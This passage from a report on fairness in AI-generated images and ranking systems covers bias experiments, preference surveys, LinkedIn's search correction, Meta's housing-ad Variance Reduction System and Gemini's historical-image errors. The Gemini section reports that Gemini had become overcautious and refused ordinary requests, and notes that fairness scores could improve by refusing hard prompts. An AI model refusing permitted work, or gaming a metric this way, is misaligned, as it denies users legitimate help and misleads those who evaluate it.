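*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test of distance against direction. Across three studies, 1,881 Americans used what they thought was a prototype image generator. They picked prompts from a list and saw four pictures for each one that the researchers had made in advance with Stable Diffusion XL. Twelve of the prompts were jobs, six with a female stereotype (such as nurse) and six with a male one (such as physicist). Participants then took an implicit association test that measured how strongly they linked brilliance with men rather than women.

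The table shows the average scores, where 0 means no link and higher means a stronger one:

| What people saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No pictures at all | – | 0.18 | – |
| All four people match the job's stereotype | 0.18 | – | – |
| At least three of the four match | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All four contradict the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

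For each job, the set of pictures that all matched the stereotype and the set that all contradicted it were equally far from 50/50. If distance mattered, the two sets should have had similar effects. In the first study, the stereotyped set made no clear difference, while the contradicting set lowered the score by 0.10. If the pictures were pooled over all twelve jobs, the two sets would look identical.

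The benefit of the contradicting pictures is doubtful, however. In the second study, they lowered the score compared with no pictures, but not clearly compared with objects. In the third, they had no benefit. Averaging the three comparisons with objects gives a reduction of about 0.04, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 0.08 to an increase of 0.01. People's stated beliefs about gender and brilliance didn't change detectably in either of the two studies that measured them.

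The stereotyped pictures did no measurable harm, but each group had around 170 people, which is enough to detect a moderate effect but not a very small one. Sim and colleagues suggest that a few more stereotyped pictures may not add much to a link that is already strong. People who used image generators more often expressed more sexist attitudes, but that correlation doesn't show which came first, or whether something else explains both.

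*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reached a different conclusion. In its preregistered survey experiment, inclusive sets of generated faces reduced people's racial and gender biases and non-inclusive sets increased them. Labelling the faces as AI-generated made no significant difference, so a warning label may not protect people much. Both results can be right, since a survey and a sorting test measure different things, but they don't give a reliable rule for estimating how much harm a skew causes.

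Another experiment, *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content*, found that people made fewer biased choices among generated items when fewer of the options were stereotyped. Some of that effect would occur even if people chose at random, because there would be fewer stereotyped items to pick.

### Which shares people prefer

People tend to rate search results higher when they match the stereotype. Kay and colleagues had participants choose a picture of a worker for a business presentation and rate the page of results it came from. Participants gave better ratings to pages with more men for mostly male jobs and to pages with more women for mostly female jobs. Under their model, for a job with 20% women, replacing an all-male page with an all-female one cuts the odds of a higher rating by about 70%.

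Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, asked people about the shares directly. Their 719 participants, representative of the United States by age, sex and ethnicity, first estimated the share of men or women in six roles, including chief executive, nurse and thief. Nine unrelated questions disguised the purpose. Each participant then saw 11 generated pictures of ten people in one of those roles, ranging from no women to ten, and said which mix was appropriate.

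About 26% chose exactly the share they had estimated, and about another third were within one person in ten of their estimate. Only 5% chose equal numbers when they believed the real numbers were unequal. 12% wanted the less common gender to be the majority, and 14% wanted only the more common gender, perhaps because they thought a picture should show a typical example. Women and men gave similar answers, as did people with more and less sexist attitudes.

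Richter and colleagues suggest that many of the near misses were people who had forgotten their earlier answer. For chief executives, however, 43% of participants chose a mix closer to equal than their estimate, and only 12% chose one further from equal. Forgetting can't fully explain that difference, because it should produce errors in both directions.

Participants also based their views of an appropriate mix on beliefs about the actual mix, which could be wrong. On average, they thought 80% of chief executives were men and wanted about 66% of those pictured to be men. The share of men in the labour statistics used earlier is 67%. Matching the statistics would therefore give participants almost the mix they wanted on average, but only because their wish to see more women than they thought existed happened to offset their underestimate of women's share.

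Equal shares did much better in the survey by Sim and colleagues, whose third study offered 525 people five written policies:

| Preferred policy | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Match the actual shares | 44% |
| Show equal numbers | 32.4% |
| It doesn't matter | 18.3% |
| Show more women than men, if this helps reduce inequality | 4% |
| Exaggerate the actual differences | 1.3% |

Some of the gap between 5% and 32.4% probably comes from the form of the question. Someone who likes equality in principle may still pick a picture with six men and four women, which Richter and colleagues didn't count as equal. Both surveys found more support for actual shares than for equal ones, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how the researchers asked.

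Women's answers also depended on what they had just seen. Those who had seen only objects most often chose to match the actual shares, while those who had seen balanced or stereotype-contradicting pictures most often chose equal numbers. Men's choices didn't shift clearly. If pictures can change which target people prefer, a survey of people who already use a skewed generator may partly reflect the generator's own output. One precaution is to ask people before showing them anything. In the interviews for *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), participants described or sketched what they expected from a prompt before seeing what three generators had produced.

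There is much less evidence on how preferences vary by country. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024) had 133 people from five world regions rank Stable Diffusion pictures, and recorded whether they felt represented and whether they noticed repeated features. But only eight participants came from Asia, and 17 of the 20 from Africa were Nigerian. To compare national preferences, researchers would need far more participants from each country and would have to ask them what share of the pictures they would prefer each group to have.

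The two American surveys didn't vary the purpose of the pictures either. Someone might want realistic shares in a news illustration and equal shares in a careers brochure, but a single answer about "AI images" in general can't show both preferences. Both surveys also covered only gender, so they can't show whether people would choose equal or population shares for race or religion, where the choice matters far more. Even a perfect survey would measure support for a target, which is different from a reason to adopt it, as Richter and colleagues acknowledge.

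*perceptions in pixels* points out that research on image search has mostly used queries that researchers picked by hand, such as the names of occupations. If people rarely use such queries, a strong effect in an experiment could still matter little in everyday use.

### Position on the page

The experiments with fixed gender mixes varied the number of women shown to participants, but didn't test whether the women's position on the page mattered. Position may matter in real results. Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches*, based on searches from the summer of 2018, found that women appeared lower on the page than men for many jobs.

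Suppose two of eight pictures show women. A simple count gives women 25% of the page wherever those pictures appear. With the usual logarithmic weights, women get 41% of the exposure if their pictures are in the first two places and 16% if they are in the last two. If exposure is the right measure, moving the two pictures should change people's estimates, and an experiment could test this without changing the number of women.

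The weights may not suit image search, which shows pictures in a grid, as the film page did in the eye-tracking study by Kang and colleagues.

AI summaries may also change how clicks are distributed among ordinary web results, but the Google data mentioned earlier don't show which ranks lost clicks. Suppose clicks on the list A A A B B B follow the logarithmic weights, and an AI summary cuts total clicks from 15% to 8% of visits, as in those data. If the first result kept all its clicks and the others lost clicks proportionally, group A's share of clicks would rise from 64.5% to about 78%. Checking for such a shift requires click or gaze data for each rank on pages with AI summaries.

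## Cases from deployed systems

Usually only the company running a live page can see who looked at what, so outsiders depend on what it publishes or what they can test as ordinary customers. LinkedIn published a test of its own system. Meta had to send figures to a reviewer under a court settlement, and independent researchers then tested its system by buying ads. Anyone who typed a prompt into Google's Gemini could see the problem.

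### LinkedIn's talent search

Geyik and colleagues, who proposed the NDKL score, also built a correction for LinkedIn's recruiter search. The reference distribution for each search was the gender mix of the candidates who matched the recruiter's criteria. If 40% of them were women, the correction aimed to give women about 40% of the places in every prefix of the list. It therefore addressed gaps between the candidates who matched and those ranked near the top, but not differences in who had a profile or listed the right skills.

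The program fills the list from the top. At each rank k, it multiplies each group's target share by k, then rounds down to get the group's minimum and up to get its maximum. If a group is below its minimum, its best remaining candidate gets the place. Otherwise, the place goes to the best remaining candidate from any group still below its maximum. For the six applicants and a 50/50 target, this gives A B A B A B, which has the lowest possible NDKL for that list. Group A still comes first in every pair and gets 57.1% of the exposure.

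In a live test at LinkedIn, the share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The average minimum skew in the top 100 rose from −0.259 to −0.011, so the group with the largest shortfall went from about 77% of its target share to about 99%. The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted didn't change significantly, and LinkedIn extended the system to all users of its recruiter product.

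LinkedIn's test is good evidence that the correction worked as designed with little harm to the business. It is weaker evidence of a benefit to candidates, because total message counts don't show whether women received more of the messages. LinkedIn also chose the reference distribution, ran the test and reported the result itself.

### The settlement over Meta's housing ads

An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram describes the people it wants to reach, and Meta's software decides which of them see the ad. In 2022 the U.S. government sued Meta, alleging that this software delivered housing ads in a discriminatory way. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* describes the suit as the department's first challenge to algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a penalty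 of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, and to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

The reference distribution is a version of the eligible pool. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), an ad's eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw in that time. The calculation is

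eligible share of a group = ads seen by eligible people in the group / ads seen by all eligible people

delivered share of a group = times this ad appeared to the group / times this ad appeared to anyone

variance = ½ Σ |delivered share − eligible share|

The settlement calls the last quantity earth mover's distance, and Meta's engineers call it shuffle distance. For categories with no order, it equals total variation distance. It is unrelated to statistical variance. If women's eligible share is 50% and 60% of the ad's appearances are to women, the variance is 10%.

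Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons for using the eligible audience as the reference. It doesn't depend on the ranking software, and it keeps ads reasonably relevant because advertisers choose whom they want to reach. Meta already limits those choices for housing ads, for example by not letting advertisers target by gender.

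The first reason is only partly right because of the weighting. Suppose an ad's criteria fit 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and in the past month each woman saw 60 ads and each man saw 40. The reference is then 60% women, although the audience is evenly split. Weighting by use makes some sense because people who scroll more give Meta more chances to show them an ad, but Meta's software also helped determine how many ads each person saw. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, argues that the goal should be independent of earlier ad delivery, which this one is not.

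### Thresholds and results

Meta had to limit variance for a certain percentage of its housing ads, not for every ad. In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out these coverage targets, with one percentage for ads whose variance had to be at most 10% and another for at most 5%. The targets rose in three stages during 2023.

The reviewer was Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid and the department accepted. The latest of its reports listed on the department's website is Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), from October of that year. This table combines its results with those from Guidehouse's June 2024 report and Guidehouse's October 2023 report, for ads that appeared at least 300 times:

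| Attribute and variance allowed | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 onwards | Result, May–August 2023 | Result, January–April 2024 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% | 93.5% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 86.7% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
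| Estimated race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 57.6% | 59.5% | 64.0% |

Ads that appeared more than 1,000 times had slightly higher targets, and Meta met those too.

Some ads would miss the thresholds by chance. If an ad appears 300 times and each appearance is equally likely to be to a man or a woman, there is about a 7% chance that its variance exceeds 5%. At 1,000 appearances, this almost never happens. The real chance is higher because one person can see the same ad many times. Targets below 100% are therefore reasonable, as are lower targets for the group that includes smaller ads.

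The 10% threshold for race can allow an ad to exclude a small group entirely. Suppose Black people make up 10% of the eligible audience but are never shown the ad, and their share of its appearances goes to White people. The variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%, so the ad would pass. It would fail the stricter threshold, but the agreement allows up to 43.2% of ads to do so.

Coverage also doesn't measure how many ads would have passed without correction. Timmaraju and colleagues report that, in a two-week live test, the more effective version of the system reduced the number of ads over the 10% threshold by 76% for gender and 54% for race. If the same reductions applied to the results for May to August 2024, about 73% of ads would have passed for gender and 65% for race without the system. This rough estimate combines different periods, but it suggests that the system made a substantial difference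 and that most ads didn't need it.

### How the system changes who sees an ad

Each time Meta can show someone an ad, it holds an automatic auction. The winner is the ad with the highest sum of the advertiser's bid and a quality score. The Variance Reduction System (VRS) multiplies a housing ad's bid by a number that raises or lowers the ad's chance of winning. Meta trained it to raise the bid when showing the ad to this person would probably bring each demographic group's share of the ad's impressions closer to its share of the eligible audience.

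The program receives a numerical summary of the person's activity, but not their gender or race. It also receives data on whether the ad has so far reached each group too much or too little. One controller handles gender and another handles race, and the system raises the bid only if both signal an increase. Otherwise it leaves the bid unchanged or, in the more effective version, lowers it, usually by enough to put the ad last in the auction.

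The live results were worse than Meta's simulations, which had predicted reductions of 92% for gender and 68% for race. In the live test, a version that could only raise bids achieved reductions of 54% for gender and 30% for race. Much of the improvement therefore came from withholding ads from people in over-served groups, which doesn't by itself show the ads to anyone else.

### Estimated race and added noise

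People state their gender in their profiles, but Meta has to estimate race. It uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures for surnames and for places:

P(race given surname and ZIP code) ∝ P(race given surname) × P(ZIP code given race)

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and a certain ZIP code is home to three in every 10,000 Black Americans and one in every 10,000 White Americans. Someone with that surname and ZIP code is then 75% likely to be Black. Meta applies a 50% threshold, so this person counts entirely as Black. Guidehouse found that changing the threshold changed measured coverage, but accepted 50% as standard practice.

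Meta then adds random noise to each group's counts, a technique called differential privacy, so nobody can work out one person's estimated race from changes in the totals. The noise makes a fair ad look less fair on average, for the same reason a small sample does. But Guidehouse points out two exceptions. If more ads are just above a threshold than just below it, noise can move more ads down across it than up. Meta also sets negative counts to zero, which can lower the variance of ads with few appearances. Guidehouse concluded that neither effect changed the verdict.

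In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) question the need for the noise, because anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can calculate the same estimate. They also say Meta hasn't told the public or the reviewer how much noise it adds, but Guidehouse says a January 2023 agreement between Meta and the government defines the settings.

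### What the reviewer could check

Guidehouse recalculated every coverage figure and got exactly the numbers Meta had reported. This confirms Meta's arithmetic, but Guidehouse worked from Meta's totals for each ad and couldn't see the individual records behind them. It tested the earlier steps, such as sampling and race estimation, by running invented data through them.

Meta estimates each eligible audience from a sample of a few thousand people. In the tests in the October 2023 report, 39.2% of the invented ads met the 5% threshold for race when Guidehouse used the full audience, compared with 43.6% with Meta's samples and 41.4% with Guidehouse's own random samples. A small sample usually makes coverage look worse, so the higher shares may mean that these ads were clustered just above the threshold.

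The 4.4-point difference is larger than the 2.7-point margin by which Meta met the same target in early 2024. This doesn't show that Meta missed the target, because invented ads may not behave like real ones. Guidehouse accepted the sampling because the agreement allows it and because Meta's samples met a common statistical standard, a margin of error of five percentage points, which requires 385 people. But when the allowed variance is only 5%, a sample of 385 can be off by as much as the threshold. Meta's usual sample of about 6,000 has a much smaller margin, roughly 1.3 points for an even split.

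Meta found that a software fault had made some samples too small until mid-January 2024. Its figures had also omitted some housing ads that had more than one category label. Guidehouse estimated the effects of both problems and concluded that Meta had still met every target.

### The independent test

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's cooperation by buying each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad to turn the system on and once undeclared. The ads were actually for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, because leaving a genuine housing ad undeclared would break Meta's rules. Each ran for a day on a budget of $20 and appeared about 1,500 times on average.

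The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, in lists of 30,000 people with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who saw an ad, but it reports their region, so the researchers took Black voters from some regions and White voters from others to infer viewers' race from their region. Six ads, two attributes and three sets of audiences made 36 pairs.

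In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. It fell below 5% in 15 of those pairs. Gender variance was below 5% in 15 of its 18 pairs even without the system, so there was little to correct.

These figures are partly circular because the researchers couldn't see the eligible shares and estimated them by averaging the delivered shares of the ads that had the system turned on. Those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. But the estimate, 42% Black and 58% White, almost matches the 43% and 57% the researchers got separately by checking how many voters on their lists had matching Meta accounts. The finding that the system reduces variance is therefore fairly solid.

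With the system turned on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. Most of that increase follows from the drop in reach, since reaching 9.82% fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%. The two versions of each ad went to different audiences to avoid competing with each other, so competition from other advertisers could have affected the results for individual pairs.

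In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it with the system on. Critics call this levelling down, because it reduces a gap without helping anyone. The settlement doesn't rule this out. The settlement also counts appearances instead of people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times matches an even split exactly.

Imana and colleagues then tried dividing the $20 equally between four separate campaigns, one for each combination of race and gender. In most comparisons, every group saw more of the ad than with Meta's system, and at a lower cost. This shows that fairer delivery doesn't have to reduce reach. But the method uses each person's group directly, which Meta designed its system to avoid, and equal budgets don't guarantee equal shares of appearances.

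The coverage rule could also leave out the ads shown most often, since it counts an ad with a million appearances the same as one with a thousand. In a sample of almost 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% had 78.9% of all appearances. A company allowed to miss the target on 19% of its ads could therefore leave most appearances uncorrected. Imana and colleagues present this as a possibility and did not find Meta doing it. Guidehouse's figures show no sign of it, since coverage was slightly higher for ads with over 1,000 appearances than for the whole set, though an ad with 1,000 appearances is still small. Imana and colleagues recommend separate targets for small and large ads, which would close this gap.

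The settlement covers only sex and estimated race, and the system checks each separately. An ad shown only to Black women and White men could therefore score zero on both, as in the earlier example of older men and younger women. Ebadolahi lists the lack of protection for such intersectional groups among the system's main shortcomings.

### Job and credit ads, and the end of oversight

*An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) reports that Meta extended the system to US job and credit ads in October 2023. The settlement didn't require this, and its targets don't cover those ads. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as housing, 43–44% of its impressions went to Black people. With a job or credit label, 55–60% went to Black people, close to the 60–65% without the system. They tested only one ad this way, but the difference suggests that Meta's voluntary version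 was much weaker than the one a court could enforce.

Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. Meta's duties to run the system, report every four months and accept outside review applied only during the term of the settlement, so nothing in it required Meta to continue after that date. The public record does not show whether Meta kept the system, changed it or switched it off when the term ended. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, dated January 2025, lists no reviewer's report after the one from October 2024, which Guidehouse revised that December. The last update on Meta's own page is from December 2023.

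### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers from 1943. Users also posted similar pictures of popes, Vikings and American founders. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. It brought the feature back in late August, at first for paying users.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, wrote in a blog post that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people. The tuning was meant for open requests, such as a picture of someone walking a dog, where users around the world might not want to see only one ethnicity. It failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Raghavan gave no target shares or score.

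A numerical score wouldn't have detected the error if it used the same target for every prompt. If the target is equal shares for four racial groups and a system draws American founders with 25% from each, the total variation distance is zero. Measured against the historical record, in which all the founders were White, it is 0.75. A correction for open prompts therefore has to check whether a prompt already determines who should appear. EquiSteer does this for prompts that specify a gender, but "a German soldier in 1943" doesn't specify race, so the check also needs historical knowledge.

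Raghavan's second explanation was that Gemini had become too cautious and refused some ordinary requests. Scores based only on the people in completed pictures would not reflect these refusals, and could improve if the system refused the prompts it handled worst.

### The federal order on neutral AI

Gemini's pictures helped to shape federal policy. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order applies to language models that federal agencies buy, not to the versions that everyone else uses. It sets two principles:

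- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** models must be nonpartisan, and developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into their outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideology, and says that in AI this includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". A hidden instruction to diversify pictures or characters would probably break the second principle, but the same instruction from a user wouldn't. The order's definition of a language model covers systems that write natural-language answers, so it's unclear whether it includes separate image generators, even though the order's first example was about pictures.

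In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to get enough documentation from vendors to judge whether a model complies. This includes rules for acceptable use, a summary of the model and its limits, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Vendors can explain their choices through documents such as system prompts and test results, and don't have to hand over the model's weights.

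Neither document gives a reference distribution, a divergence formula or a tolerance. A question about who signed the Declaration of Independence needs none of these, because the answer is a matter of record. But the principles don't determine whether 33%, 50% or 77% of invented chief executives should be women. They also restrict only deliberate choices. If ordinary training makes most invented executives women without anyone intending it, as may have happened with the models Zheng and colleagues tested, it is hard to say whether the model is neutral.

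### Who chose, who checked and what followed

| Case | Who chose the reference | Who could check | What followed a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn search | LinkedIn | LinkedIn, which published its test | No outside penalty |
| Meta, housing ads | Meta and the Justice Department | A reviewer using Meta's totals, and researchers who bought ads | An explanation and a plan to fix it; after two misses in a row, a dispute process that could end in court |
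| Meta, job and credit ads | Meta | Researchers who bought ads | Nothing under the settlement |
| Gemini pictures | Google | Any user | Public criticism and a six-month pause |
| Federal purchases | The president's order, in general principles only | The agency, from the vendor's documents and users' reports | Time to fix the problem, then possibly a cancelled contract, with the vendor paying to remove the model |

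Meta had the most formal arrangement, but a missed target wouldn't have led to an automatic fine. Even after two misses, the government would have had to negotiate for at least 60 days before asking the court to act. Google had no comparable agreement and withdrew its feature within days, because people could see the problem in a single picture. Someone who never sees a housing ad can't know that others did, so problems like Meta's can go unnoticed unless somebody collects figures on the whole audience.

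An agreed number made Meta's results verifiable, but it also determined what the company had to improve. The reviewer received no information on costs and had no duty to check how many people each ad reached, so the loss of reach became known only when outsiders paid for their own test. A federal agency, by contrast, can ask a vendor for almost any evidence of neutrality, but it would have to choose a reference distribution for invented people itself before it could say that a model had missed it.
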